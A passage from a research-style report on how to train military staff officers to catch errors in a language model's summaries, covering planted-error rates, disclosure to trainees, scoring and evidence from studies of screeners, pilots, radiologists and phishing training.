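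The officer's 5% is closer to the rate at airports. The evidence of a benefit there comes from comparing airports, not from randomly assigning some people to see planted items. Planting few errors takes little time, but these experiments do not show that it would help as much as planting many did.

### Keeping planted errors out of real orders

A screener who misses a projected gun does no harm, because the gun exists only on the screen. But the officer's summary goes to other people, so if the officer misses a planted false claim that a bridge is open, a commander may send a convoy there.

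Suppose trainers plant errors in 50 of 1,000 summaries, and the model makes 20 errors of its own. Before the planting, an officer who caught 44% of errors would have let through about 11 of the model's 20. If planting raises the catch rate to 71%, the officer will let through only about 6 of the model's errors, but also 14 or 15 planted ones. Without a way to remove the planted errors, the exercise would nearly double the number of wrong summaries that leave the officer's desk.

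The software therefore has to stop every altered summary when the officer tries to forward it, whether the officer objected to it, approved it or never opened the report. Copying needs the same control, because a check on the "send" button would miss a sentence that the officer pastes into the evening brief or reads out over the radio. One precaution is to disable copying until the officer has made a decision and the software has disclosed any planted error. No similar control can stop someone reading over the officer's shoulder, so trainers should not plant errors on a screen that others use for live decisions.

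The message should also correct the planted claim by showing the true one beside it, because an officer who has just read that a bridge is open may remember it as open an hour later. The software should then restore the model's original summary and require a fresh check, as airports do with the bag. The original has the usual 2% chance of being wrong, and an officer who has just found the trainers' error may feel that the job is done. For the same reason, a message saying that the trainers altered nothing should add that the summary may still be wrong.

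If the software loses its link to the record of planted errors, it should hold summaries or switch to unaltered ones before anyone forwards more. A separate log should list every alteration, who saw it and when the software withdrew it, so that staff can trace any that get passed on. Holding summaries can delay a warning, and a delayed warning can be as harmful as a wrong one. Trainers may therefore prefer not to plant errors in urgent reports, although officers would then get no practice with planted errors on the summaries where a miss matters most.

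Another design plants errors only in summaries of invented reports, so no real summary contains one. Some checked-baggage screening systems similarly show complete images of bags that are not on the belt. Buser and colleagues note that staff can vet these images beforehand and can include harmless bags to measure false alarms. Trainers could likewise include sound summaries of invented reports and count how many an officer rejects. But if an invented report were passed on as real, it would add an event that never happened to the headquarters' picture of the enemy, and there would be no true version to restore.

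### Planted targets and wrong advice

All these studies planted targets in the raw material people were searching: a signal on a display, a gun in a bag, a letter among other letters. None planted errors in an aid's advice. The nearest equivalent for the officer would be a fake enemy movement in an incoming report, which would test whether the officer spots movements, not whether they check the model.

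The difference could affect what people learn. A screener who finds a projected gun has no reason to trust the X-ray machine less, but an officer who finds a false claim in a summary does have reason to trust the model less, unless the officer remembers that the trainers planted it. Expecting more errors might then lead the officer to stop using the model, which the experiments on signals and luggage could not have shown.

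The task also differs. A searcher can recognise a gun by sight, but the officer has to compare the summary with the report, and the summary may influence what the officer looks for. The Berlin experiments did plant wrong advice, but in short simulations rather than months of routine work with mostly sound advice.

Disclosing planted errors during live work might protect the model's reputation better than a course does. If the software identifies each planted error, the officer can count the trainers' errors separately from the model's. In the mixture described here, 7% of summaries are wrong, but the model gets only 2% wrong and trainers planted the rest. An officer who keeps separate counts can expect the 7% overall and still know the model's own error rate.

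## How people behave when they expect planted errors

A staff officer may know that the model gets only 2% of summaries wrong and still search every summary in class for mistakes, because the trainers have planted some and are keeping score. This is test expectancy, which differs from overestimating the model's error rate because the officer correctly believes that errors are common in the classroom and rare at work.

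Behaviour can still change a great deal between class and work. The officer in the earlier example who judges summaries by how they read, and weighs both kinds of mistake equally, does best by objecting more readily in class. That officer will catch 62% of errors in class and 17% at work, with the same skill and no base-rate distortion.

Another officer, who has come to believe that the model itself gets 20% of summaries wrong, would also score 62% in class, so trainers could not tell the two apart by their scores. They would have to ask each officer how often the model errs when nobody has tampered with it, or watch the officers at work, where the misinformed one would keep objecting too readily for a while. Telling that officer the true rate might help, but it would not help the other, who already knows it.

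### Pilots who know what is coming

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, usually knowing which emergency they are about to face. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in simulated emergencies. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they had not practised. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, list the emergencies as a stall, wind shear and an engine failure, and report that pilots responded more slowly when surprised.

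A trainer who had seen only the rehearsed versions would have passed everyone. But the unrehearsed versions were unfamiliar as well as unexpected, and Geven thought that pilots lacked practice in recognising the different forms an emergency can take. So the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from whether pilots expected the emergency.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, came closer to isolating the effect of surprise by giving 20 pilots the same stall twice. In a stall the wings lose lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover. The pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, first practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. In one test they knew a stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the other, the experimenters told them they were starting a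 separate study of disorientation, asked them to climb at the landmark and pay attention to how the climb felt, and triggered the stall about five seconds before the pilots reached the landmark. Half the pilots had the announced stall first and half had the surprise first.

| Recovery step | Pilots who did it when the stall was announced | Pilots who did it when the stall was a surprise |
|---|---|---|
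| Switched off automatic thrust before other actions | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed the nose down first | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Dealt with stall warnings promptly and set off no late ones | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot followed more of the steps when surprised. The same pilots flew both tests in one session, so a difference in skill cannot explain the result. Several pilots said the supposed change of study took them out of "performance mode", which also fairly describes what trainees lose when they leave the classroom.

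The pilots also took 4.1 seconds to react to the surprise stall, against 2.0 seconds for the announced one. Part of that delay arose because the experimenters had just asked them to look away from their instruments and rate how sick they felt. With the announced stall, the pilots knew what would go wrong and almost exactly when, which is more warning than a staff officer would normally get. An officer who knows only that some summaries contain errors has less of an advantage, so the gap between how officers behave in class and at work may be smaller. All 20 pilots recovered safely both times, although the surprise made them depart from the procedure.

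Unpredictable practice may narrow the gap. In a later simulator experiment, ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures knowing in advance what would fail and how to respond. Ten others practised with more varied failures and knew at first only that something would fail. When both groups then faced a new combination of engine and rudder trouble without warning, nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. The groups did not differ reliably in handling a false airspeed reading, which neither had practised. This fits the Berlin finding that people learn most about the kind of failure they have experienced.

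The pilots whose practice was unpredictable had taken longer to identify the rudder failures while practicing, so a trainer who compared the two courses by how quickly trainees found the fault would have chosen the worse one. The experiment changed unpredictability and variety together and tested pilots immediately after practice, so it cannot show which of the two helped or how long the benefit would last.

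### Guessing from the routine

Trainees also learn what their trainers tend to do. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* observes that pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest oddity during take-off as an engine failure, though real aircraft can go wrong in many other ways. Even in the announced condition of the stall experiment, one pilot suspected that something would happen before the landmark.

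If trainers plant exactly two errors in every ten summaries, a class will soon notice. An officer who has found two by the sixth summary can stop checking, and one who has found none by the eighth knows that the last two are wrong. Both may score well by counting. Trainers can prevent this by altering each summary independently with a probability of 20%. Ten summaries will then contain no planted errors about 11% of the time and exactly two about 30% of the time.

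Predictable placement or timing can also give planted errors away. Officers learn to focus on the second paragraph if the trainer always changes a place name there, and to relax in the morning if the errors always come after lunch.

### Errors that look planted

People may be able to tell that an error was planted. In threat image projection at airports, the projected weapon can fail to blend into the image of the real bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine screeners, several of whom had noticed weapons lying at odd angles or apparently passing through other objects. Four mentioned weapons in places where no terrorist would hide one, such as a gun on top of a small purse. None had noticed a telltale sound or delay from the machine.

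The researchers then had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from a European airport. After the researchers corrected for having sampled extra misses, the ratings showed visible flaws in 24% of the images, an unrealistic scenario in 26%, and at least one of the two in 34%. These problems were far more common when the system had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

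Flawed images should generally be easier to catch, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate on projected weapons, which averaged 88% at that airport, probably overstates how well screeners find real weapons. The size of the overstatement is uncertain because the raters had spent an hour learning what flaws to look for, and a screener with a queue of passengers may not notice them. Screeners also rarely see real bombs, so they may misjudge what looks real.

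Style can also reveal planted errors in a summary. The trainer may write dates differently from the model, or an inserted sentence may be shorter and blunter than those around it. Suppose the officer spots 34% of planted errors this way and catches 44% of the rest by checking. The officer's score will be 63%, but the catch rate for real errors, which lack these differences in style, will still be 44%.

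Trainers can test for this before a course by showing people the summaries without the original reports and asking which ones contain planted errors. Anyone who does clearly better than chance must be using something other than a comparison with the report. An officer who knows the area might recognise a wrong bridge from memory, so people from outside the headquarters make better testers.

Reusing errors that the model made by itself, like the "organic" ones in the Marine-themed handouts, avoids the telltale signs of a planted error. The selection may still be unrealistic, because trainers will tend to remember and reuse the glaring errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more weapons into cluttered bags, where they look natural, but still putting some among loose items so that screeners keep looking there. Trainers could likewise plant most errors in long, detailed summaries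 and a few in short ones, so that officers do not learn to trust anything brief.

### Real errors mistaken for planted ones

An officer who knows that trainers plant errors may mistake a real error for a planted one. In class, an officer who assumes an error was planted is usually right. If trainers plant errors in 20% of summaries and the model is wrong in 2% of the rest, about 93% of the errors are planted. If they plant errors in 5% of summaries during live work, the share falls to about 72%. An officer who always assumes an error was planted will then be wrong more than a quarter of the time, and every time once the planting stops.

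The harm depends on what the officer does next. Correcting the summary protects the commander whether the error was planted or real. But if the model has started to leave out warnings from one type of report, and every officer who notices assumes the omission is part of an exercise, nobody will tell the people who maintain the model.

Employers run a similar risk when they send staff simulated phishing emails, harmless imitations of the messages criminals use to steal passwords. An employee who mistakes a real attack for the company's test may delete it without reporting it. Staff may also recognise the testing firm's web address, or one person may spot the test and warn the whole office. Fewer people then click on the link, although nobody has become better at recognising an attack. Officers who share a room can warn each other in the same way, so trainers who want individual scores should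 not give everyone the same altered summary at the same time.

### Radiologists in the clinic and on test sets

People don't always do better when they know they are taking a test, though the evidence so far suggests that they do. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, as part of a laboratory set with more cancers than usual. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another.

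*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes two other comparisons of this kind. Evans and colleagues slipped 100 cancer cases into clinical work slowly enough to keep the cancer rate at 1%. Six radiologists missed 30% of them, but only 12% when the same cases appeared in a test set where half the images showed cancer. Soh and colleagues found good agreement between ten radiologists' performance in the clinic and on a test, provided the test included the earlier mammograms they would normally have for comparison.

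The prevalence effect predicts the result from Evans and colleagues, but the setting changed along with the cancer rate, so either change could have caused it. Gur's result needs another explanation. Perhaps the radiologists took less care when no patient depended on the answer, or lacked information they would have had in the clinic. An officer in class may likewise lack the map on the wall, yesterday's reports and a colleague to ask, and may score lower as a result.

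Where people take a test seems to matter little when they know it is a test. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 readings of test sets by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and some at their own clinics, and found no significant difference in overall performance. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a location, but the result gives trainers little reason to think that moving a scored exercise to the officer's own desk would make it resemble routine work.

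A test could still identify the best performers even if everyone scores higher or lower on it than at work. Miglioretti and colleagues examined this by having 83 radiologists each read one of four sets of 109 mammograms. Forty-eight of them later read a fifth set. The radiologists knew that the sets contained extra cancers but not how many. The researchers compared each radiologist's rank on the test with their rank in clinical practice, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

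For sets with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, the correlation was 0.46 for finding the cases that an expert panel would have recalled (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69), but only 0.24 for correctly clearing the others. For sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. Miglioretti and colleagues find it reasonable that easy cancers would not distinguish good readers from poor ones, but less clear why a lower cancer rate would help. Even their lower rate, 14%, was about 25 times the rate in the clinical records they used.

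Chance also makes rankings less reliable when they are based on few errors. An officer who catches 70% of errors in the long run could easily catch as few as 7 or as many as 14 in a test with 15 errors. So a trainer who wants to compare officers has to choose between a short test with enough errors to measure each person and a test with rarer, harder errors that may better reflect their work.

### What to tell trainees

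Trainers who don't mention the planted errors give officers no reason to search harder than usual, so their scores are closer to routine performance. But officers who don't know the summaries were altered will blame the model for every error they notice, so silence also creates the most distortion. Silence also stops working once somebody notices the errors. In the Berlin experiment with missed alarms, students who had received only a warning recovered after a single miss, and a class may become alert just as quickly after its first planted error.

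The first error is therefore the most useful one for estimating routine performance. If each of 130 students meets one unannounced error and 44% of them catch it, trainers can estimate the group's catch rate to within about nine percentage points, but they learn almost nothing about any individual. Officers who later learn that the error was planted may also feel tricked.

A general warning is more honest, though its wording matters. Officers who hear that "the model may make mistakes" will still think the model made the planted errors. If they hear that the trainers may have altered some summaries, they can distinguish planted errors from the model's own, at least after someone shows them which were planted. They will probably search harder than usual throughout the course, so their scores may still be too high, but they won't have a set number of errors to find. Miglioretti's radiologists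 had a warning of this sort, and airport screeners work under one every day.

Announcing the injected rate is open, so it should not reduce trust in the trainers, but it can distort the score. An officer who knows that 20% of the summaries are wrong can set the ideal criterion for that rate and get the 62% described above, or keep looking until the number of errors found matches the rate. The announcement could also mislead officers who remember the number but forget what it referred to. The warehouse experiment described earlier suggests that a figure heard in advance can have a lasting effect. Trainers who announce the injected rate should therefore also give the model's own error rate.

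The separation is clearest when trainers say which session contains the planted errors. Officers can then practise hard in that session without drawing conclusions about the model, and nobody can accuse the trainers of hiding anything. But officers may also learn to check only in marked sessions. Their scores there will measure how well they check when told to, much like the 747 pilots' perfect scores in familiar emergencies. The unmarked session should show more normal behaviour, but at a 2% error rate it contains few errors to score, and the trainers would be lying if they planted more after saying they would not.

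For most courses, the best choice is probably to tell officers how often the model errs by itself, and to warn them that some summaries will contain planted errors, which will be more common than the model's own. Trainers can withhold the injected rate and the location of the errors until each exercise ends. Officers need the model's own error rate for their work, but knowing the injected rate would only help them guess better in class.

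### Concealment and deception

Some questions seem to require concealment. Landman and colleagues could not have surprised the pilots with a stall if they had told them about it beforehand. They included a question about disorientation in a questionnaire to support the cover story, and waited until both tests were over to ask how surprised the pilots had been. Similarly, a headquarters that wants to know whether officers check summaries on an ordinary day cannot tell them in advance which day it will be watching.

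A trainer who says that some of this week's summaries will contain planted errors is only withholding which ones, whereas a trainer who presents altered summaries as the model's ordinary output is deceiving the trainees. The pilots had given written consent to take part in an experiment, which an ethics committee had approved. Officers on a compulsory course may be unable to refuse, which makes deceiving them harder to justify.

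Deception can also do practical damage. An officer who has spent an evening responding to an invented enemy movement may hesitate over the next genuine report, in case it is an exercise too. Trainers need officers to believe them when they say a test is over.

The usual reply is that trainers can debrief officers afterwards, explaining what they concealed and why, and identifying every planted error. This also helps the training, because officers can stop blaming the model for errors it did not make. Debriefing may not undo the effect completely, since someone who has thought the model unreliable for a week could easily still half-believe it after a ten-minute explanation. It also makes the concealment harder to repeat, because those officers will suspect the next exercise and may warn the next class.

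Asking for consent in advance avoids much of the difficulty. At the start of a course or posting, officers can agree that trainers may plant errors at unannounced times and will reveal each one before anyone acts on it. Officers will then be a little more alert than if they knew nothing. This may fade over several months, though a reminder each time the software reveals a planted error would counteract the fading.

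### What a training score can predict

A good score in an announced test shows that an officer can find errors when looking for them, but the pilots' results are a reason not to assume that the officer will look at three in the morning with eleven more summaries waiting. A poor score is more informative, since an officer who misses errors while looking for them will probably miss them at work too. The results from Gur's radiologists suggest that even this isn't certain, particularly if the classroom lacks information that officers normally have.

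Officers' scores may rise during a course because they have become better at comparing summaries with reports, or at predicting which errors the trainers will plant and where. If someone else prepares the final test, with different kinds of errors placed in a different pattern, scores that stay high are more likely to reflect skill.

If officers reject many good summaries in class, that is not evidence that the course has made them too suspicious, unless they continue to do so at work. An officer who adjusts correctly to the lower error rate at work will reject far fewer good summaries there than in class.

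Sensitivity should carry over from training to the job better than the catch rate, because in principle it does not change when officers become more or less willing to reject the AI's output. Trainers can calculate it if they also count false rejections. But even sensitivity will look too high if the planted errors are recognizably artificial, or if officers read more attentively in class than on the job.

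## Ways to choose and correct the rate

Trainees need to see many errors to practise recognising them, but few to learn correctly how often the aid fails. These aims conflict when a single injection rate has to serve both. Trainers can avoid the conflict by pursuing the aims at different times or by different means.

People may also need to see fewer errors than trainers suppose to learn to recognize them. The closest thing to a comparison of injected rates comes from phishing experiments, in which people sort emails into fraudulent and genuine. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) tested people on emails that were 20% phishing, trained them on a set with 25%, 50% or 75% phishing, and tested them again at 20%. People trained at higher rates caught more of the phishing emails in the final test, but also flagged more of the genuine ones.

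*Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?* (Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez, 2024) analysed two such experiments, each with about 300 people and 40 training emails. The training rate had a large effect on people's criterion, with those who trained on 30 phishing emails readier to call an email phishing than those who trained on ten. It had no significant effect on their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell phishing emails from genuine ones. The group with 30 also became more confident in their answers, while the group with ten became less confident.

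Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, found that detailed feedback helped people distinguish phishing from genuine emails more than feedback that only gave the right answer. A trainer might therefore teach the staff officer more by pointing out the line in the report that shows the bridge is closed than by planting another error.

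These experiments are only a limited guide to choosing a rate. The lowest training rate was 25%, so they cannot show that one or two errors teach as much as ten. Participants also worked without an aid, so the experiments cannot show whether the training would make people lose trust in a useful one.

### Many errors first, then few

Suppose a course begins with 30 summaries, six of them wrong, and continues with 100, two of them wrong. An officer who learns in the ideal way described earlier, starting from a uniform prior, will have these expected rates:

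after the first phase: (1 + 6) / (2 + 30) = 21.9%

after the second phase: (1 + 6 + 2) / (2 + 30 + 100) = 6.8%

The second phase removes about three quarters of the distortion, but at five minutes per summary it takes eight hours and 20 minutes. The first phase takes two and a half hours at the same pace, so together they would fill more than a fifth of a 48-hour elective. Reaching 5% would take a second phase of 180 summaries, or 15 hours. Someone also has to check the second batch beforehand so that trainees can learn which summaries were wrong, though later classes can reuse it.

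An expected rate of 6.8% is still more than three times the true rate. If a check takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of errors, the officer who expects this rate will waste time checking when an uncaught error would lose between 163 and 556 minutes. After the first phase alone, that range would start at 51 minutes.

The order of the phases matters if the officer gives recent summaries more weight, though it makes no difference to an ideal learner, who weights every summary equally. With a learning rate of 0.03 and a starting expectation of 50%, the officer finishes with an average expectation of 3.4% if the phase with few errors comes last, and 13.7% if it comes first. Putting that phase last also means that if detection drops after the switch from frequent errors to rare ones, as Colquhoun and Baddeley found, a trainer is still there to point out what the officer has missed.

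Telling trainees what the phases are could help as much as the second phase itself. If trainers explain that they planted the errors in the first 30 summaries and left the next 100 as the model wrote them, the officer can treat only the second batch as evidence about the model. The officer's expected error rate is then (1 + 2) / (2 + 100), or 2.9%. This works only if the officer believes and remembers the explanation, and if the second batch is a fair sample. About 13% of random batches of 100 would contain no errors, so trainers may prefer to choose a batch with two errors.

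### One early failure and a long correct run

A shorter course might show one wrong summary first, then only correct ones. After one wrong summary and 20 correct ones, which together take an hour and 45 minutes, an ideal learner expects 8.7% of summaries to be wrong. After one wrong summary and 100 correct ones, the learner expects 1.9%.

The Berlin experiment with one early wrong diagnosis gives this design some support. The extra checking lasted through twenty correct diagnoses, although the benefit in errors caught may not have lasted that long. The experiment cannot show whether a failure halfway through would have worked as well.

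The evidence for it also covers only wrong advice. Practice with one kind of failure did little to prepare people for the other, so a course on summaries would need to include at least one false claim and one omission.

A course with two errors in 42 summaries would leave an ideal learner expecting errors in 6.8% of summaries, the same as the two-phase course, and would take three and a half hours instead of nearly eleven. But the officer would practise on two errors instead of eight. If trainees caught 44% of errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, nearly a third of them would miss both, so a trainer would have to point out each error afterwards.

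### Correcting for a changed base rate

Trainers can also keep the error rate high in class and teach officers how to adjust for the lower rate at work. Suppose 60% of wrong summaries and 10% of correct ones look suspicious to the officer. The table shows the results for 1,000 summaries at each rate.

| | In class, 20% wrong | At work, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries that look suspicious | 120 of 200 | 12 of 20 |
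| Correct summaries that look suspicious | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of suspicious summaries that are wrong | 60% | 11% |
| Share of other summaries that are wrong | 10% | 0.9% |

The officer is equally good at spotting errors in both columns, but suspicion is a much weaker sign of error at work because there are many more correct summaries to suspect wrongly.

The general correction uses odds, the chance that a summary is wrong divided by the chance that it is right:

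odds at work = odds in class × [*p*(work) / (1 − *p*(work))] ÷ [*p*(class) / (1 − *p*(class))]

Here *p* is the overall error rate in each setting. A 60% chance of error equals odds of 1.5. Moving from a setting with a 20% error rate to one with a 2% rate divides those odds by 12.25, which gives 0.122, or a probability of 11%.

In class, an officer who rejects every suspicious summary without opening the report is right more often than not. At work, only about 11% of suspicious summaries are wrong, so the same habit would be a mistake almost nine times in ten. But 11% is still well above the 3.7% at which checking becomes worthwhile when an error loses 300 minutes. Opening the report is therefore the right response to suspicion in both places, and officers can learn that rule without arithmetic.

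The correction assumes that planted errors look like real ones. If the trainers had chosen glaring examples, so that only 30% of the model's own errors looked suspicious, just under 6% of suspicious summaries at work would be wrong.

### Stated rates and experienced rates

People change their behaviour when they hear an aid's error rates, though no experiment here shows them making this particular correction. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people look for mines in sonar images with an aid that drew a box around suspected mines. In one block of 100 images, the aid raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. In another, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Half the images in each block contained a mine, so the aid was wrong on 17 images in both.

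Before each block, half the participants were told what the aid's false alarm rate would be. The other half became more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more alarms, even though mines were no more common. The informed group's criterion for reporting a mine hardly changed. Informed participants also trusted the aid more, but were no better at telling mines from other objects.

Telling people the rate can keep their responses from shifting with an aid's. But Knocton and colleagues changed only the mix of the aid's errors, not the overall error rate. An officer who moves from a 20% error rate to 2% has to adjust to a change in the overall rate, often weeks after being told what it would be.

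The form of the statement matters too. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, asked 60 students to keep a drifting circle on target while checking drone photographs for threats with the help of an automated detector. The students had to leave the circle unattended to look at the photographs. One group was told how often the detector was right overall. Another was told its predictive values, which are the chance of a threat after an alert and the chance of no threat when there was no alert. A third was told what share of threats it detected and what share of harmless scenes it correctly passed.

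When the less reliable version of the detector was silent, there was a 92% chance that no threat was present. People who were told the predictive values accepted its silence without checking in 84% of cases, compared with 47% for those who knew only its overall accuracy and 38% for those who knew its detection rates. The detection-rate group also had the lowest total scores. To use their figures, they would have needed to combine them with the frequency of threats, which nobody had told them.

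Du and colleagues give the example of a baggage alarm that detects 95% of threats and passes 95% of harmless bags. If one bag in a hundred holds a threat, only 16% of its alarms indicate a real threat. They cite evidence that people reason more accurately with counts than with probabilities. Trainers would therefore do better to tell officers that "about 110 summaries in 1,000 will look suspicious, and 12 of those will be wrong" than to tell them that 60% of errors look suspicious.

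Telling people a precise error rate can also mislead them. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) cites an experiment by Wiegmann in which some people agreed with an aid about as often as it was said to be right. If an aid is right 80% of the time in a task with two possible answers, someone who always agrees with it scores 80%, while someone who agrees with a random 80% of its answers scores only 68%. An officer who hears that 2% of summaries are wrong might similarly feel obliged to find two in every hundred. Du and colleagues nearly recommend the same mistake when they treat 92% as the ideal rate of accepting the detector's silence. Since people cannot tell when a silent detector has missed a threat, checking a random 8% of silences would find only 8% of the missed threats.

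Experience has the opposite weakness, because it can lead people to neglect rare events, as in the gambling experiments by Hertwig and colleagues. Telling an officer the error rate might therefore keep them alert through a long run of correct summaries. But in the Berlin experiments, words alone had less effect than words and experience together, so combining the two seems sensible.

### Where errors occur

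The officer cannot tell from an overall error rate which summaries to check. Suppose the model is wrong in 11% of summaries that combine several reports and in 1% of the others, that one summary in ten is of the combined kind, and that each error loses 300 minutes. The overall rate is still 2%. Checking all 1,000 summaries would take 10,000 minutes and save 5,400. Checking only the 100 combined ones would take 1,000 minutes and save 2,970. An officer who knows where errors occur can therefore save time by checking, even though nine of the 20 errors are in summaries left unchecked.

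Woroch and colleagues tested this kind of teaching for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Sixteen people with no air traffic management experience used an aid that suggested routes to help them reroute flights around storms while doing two other tasks. All heard that the aid's reliability would vary. Half also saw three slides explaining that one of its algorithms worked well for eastbound flights and another for westbound flights, and kept a printed summary. The trained group chose better routes when the other tasks were demanding, but not when they were light and everyone had time to compare routes. The trained group also said they relied more on the aid when it was reliable, while the untrained group reported about the same reliance throughout.

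That is encouraging for an officer on a busy night, but each group had only eight people, and the trained participants could tell from two on-screen labels whether to trust the aid. Users of a language model are unlikely to get such clear signs of where it is weak.

Two earlier studies found less benefit. In one of them, *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) told some air traffic controllers that a tool that detects conflicts between aircraft would be less reliable when certain aircraft left their flight plans. These controllers trusted the tool less in those situations but performed no better overall than the others. They reported more real conflicts but also more false ones, so even teaching people where a tool fails may lower their criterion for reporting a problem.

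In the other study, *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people doing three tasks at once that the automation for one of them was either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" reliable. According to Du and colleagues, this information did not seem to benefit trust or performance compared with an earlier study in which people did not have it. The information covered how often the automation would succeed in a given context, but not what would make it fail.

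Telling people what an aid considers may help them judge when to follow it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid that gave the right direction on 28 of 32 turns. The rules of navigation favoured turning right, but sometimes a left turn was safer. In an earlier study with a similar aid, students followed correct advice to turn left only 48% of the time. When the new aid took the rules into account and students knew that it did, they followed such advice 61% of the time. They also followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%.

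The comparison is between two separate studies that differed in the aid as well as the instructions, so the explanation may not account for all of the difference in results. In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues randomly varied whether students saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, and found that seeing it made no significant difference to how often students followed the aid. But the confidence figures were not very informative, since they ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid was wrong on 41% of the hardest problems and none of the easiest. Students followed the aid less on hard problems whether or not they saw the figures.

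It might help to explain to the officer that the model reads only today's reports. The officer could then see why the model might list a bridge that closed last week as open, and would know to check claims that depend on older information. Trainers could plant most of their errors in such claims. The injected rate would still be too high, but the officer would learn which claims to check. Trainers need to revise the explanation whenever a new version of the model makes errors in different kinds of claims.

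### Counting good summaries that trainees reject

If a score counts only caught errors, an officer who rejects everything gets full marks. Such a score can also rank trainees in the wrong order. Suppose one officer catches 80% of errors and rejects 30% of good summaries, while another catches 60% and rejects 5%. The second is better at telling wrong summaries from good ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.9 against 1.4, but would score lower. In 1,000 summaries at work, 20 of them with errors, the first officer would catch four more errors than the second and reject 245 more good summaries.

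Scoring trainees only on the errors they catch would also distort the choice of an injection rate. In the 2019 phishing experiment, a trainer who looked only at caught phishing emails would have chosen the highest training rate, because the score would have left out the extra false alarms.

Deducting a point for each good summary rejected is an improvement, but it still rewards officers for using the criterion that suits the classroom. To reward the criterion that suits work, trainers have to adjust the deductions for the difference in error rates. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful at work, a wrongly rejected summary should lose 12.25 times as many points as a missed error in a class with 20% errors. If a missed error is 12.25 times as harmful at work, the deductions should be equal. Officers should lose points for a wrong rejection only when it is their final decision. They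 should lose no points for opening the report, only the time it takes, or they will learn not to check.

It is uncertain whether people would respond to such a score. In the 2024 analysis, Singh and colleagues found no significant difference in criterion or sensitivity between people who gained a point for each correct answer and people who also lost a point for each wrong one. But the deduction was the same for both kinds of mistake, so people had no reason to change their criterion. Unequal deductions might have had an effect.

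### An experiment that would settle the choice

The phishing experiments are a good model because they measured each person before and after training, and used the same test rate for everyone. An experiment on injected rates would need to add an aid, a group that meets no errors, a test at a much lower rate and a delay. With short reports that take a minute to check, it could compare these six courses:

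| Course | Summaries | Wrong summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 120 | 0 |
| 5% | 120 | 6 |
| 10% | 120 | 12 |
| 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 20%, short | 30 | 6 |
| Two phases | 30, then 100 | 6, then 2 |

The short 20% course is included because a higher error rate normally also means more errors. It has six errors, as the 5% course does, so the two can be compared at different rates with the same number of errors. Comparing it with the longer 20% course shows the effect of more practice at the same rate.

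Within each course, the experimenters would randomly give each person one of two explanations. Half would hear only that the model can make mistakes. The other half would hear that the model itself gets 2% wrong and, in courses with added errors, that trainers have added more. Everyone would get the same detailed feedback after each training summary. Participants would agree beforehand that the experimenters might withhold some information until the end.

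The test would consist of 500 new summaries over several days, ten of them wrong. Participants would get no feedback, and time spent checking would hurt their performance on a second task. A month later, they would return for 250 more summaries, five of them wrong. The experimenters would record missed errors, good summaries rejected, reports opened, time spent and performance on the second task. They would also let participants write some summaries by hand, to see who stops using the model. They should wait until the end of each stage to ask what error rate participants expect, because asking after every summary might keep participants thinking about errors.

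A study with ten errors per person would need about 75 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in catch rate, assuming people's true catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Twelve groups would need 900 people and up to about 13,000 hours. A smaller first study could compare just the warning, 5% and 20% courses with no mention of planted errors, which would need 225 people.

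If base-rate distortion is harmful, people from the undisclosed 20% course should reject more good summaries in the test than people from the 5% course, or neglect the second task more, without catching enough extra errors to justify it. Disclosure should shrink that difference if people can keep planted errors separate from the model's own. If the difference disappears within the first hundred summaries, trainers can worry less about the rate and choose whichever course takes the least time. If, a month later, people from the 20% course are no better at telling wrong summaries from right ones than people who only received a warning, there would be little reason to plant so many errors.

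## What rate to use for language models in military staff work

The calculations so far assume that the staff officer's model makes a serious error in 2% of summaries. A trainer in a real headquarters would have to decide what counts as a serious error and then measure the rate.

### Errors per sentence and errors per summary

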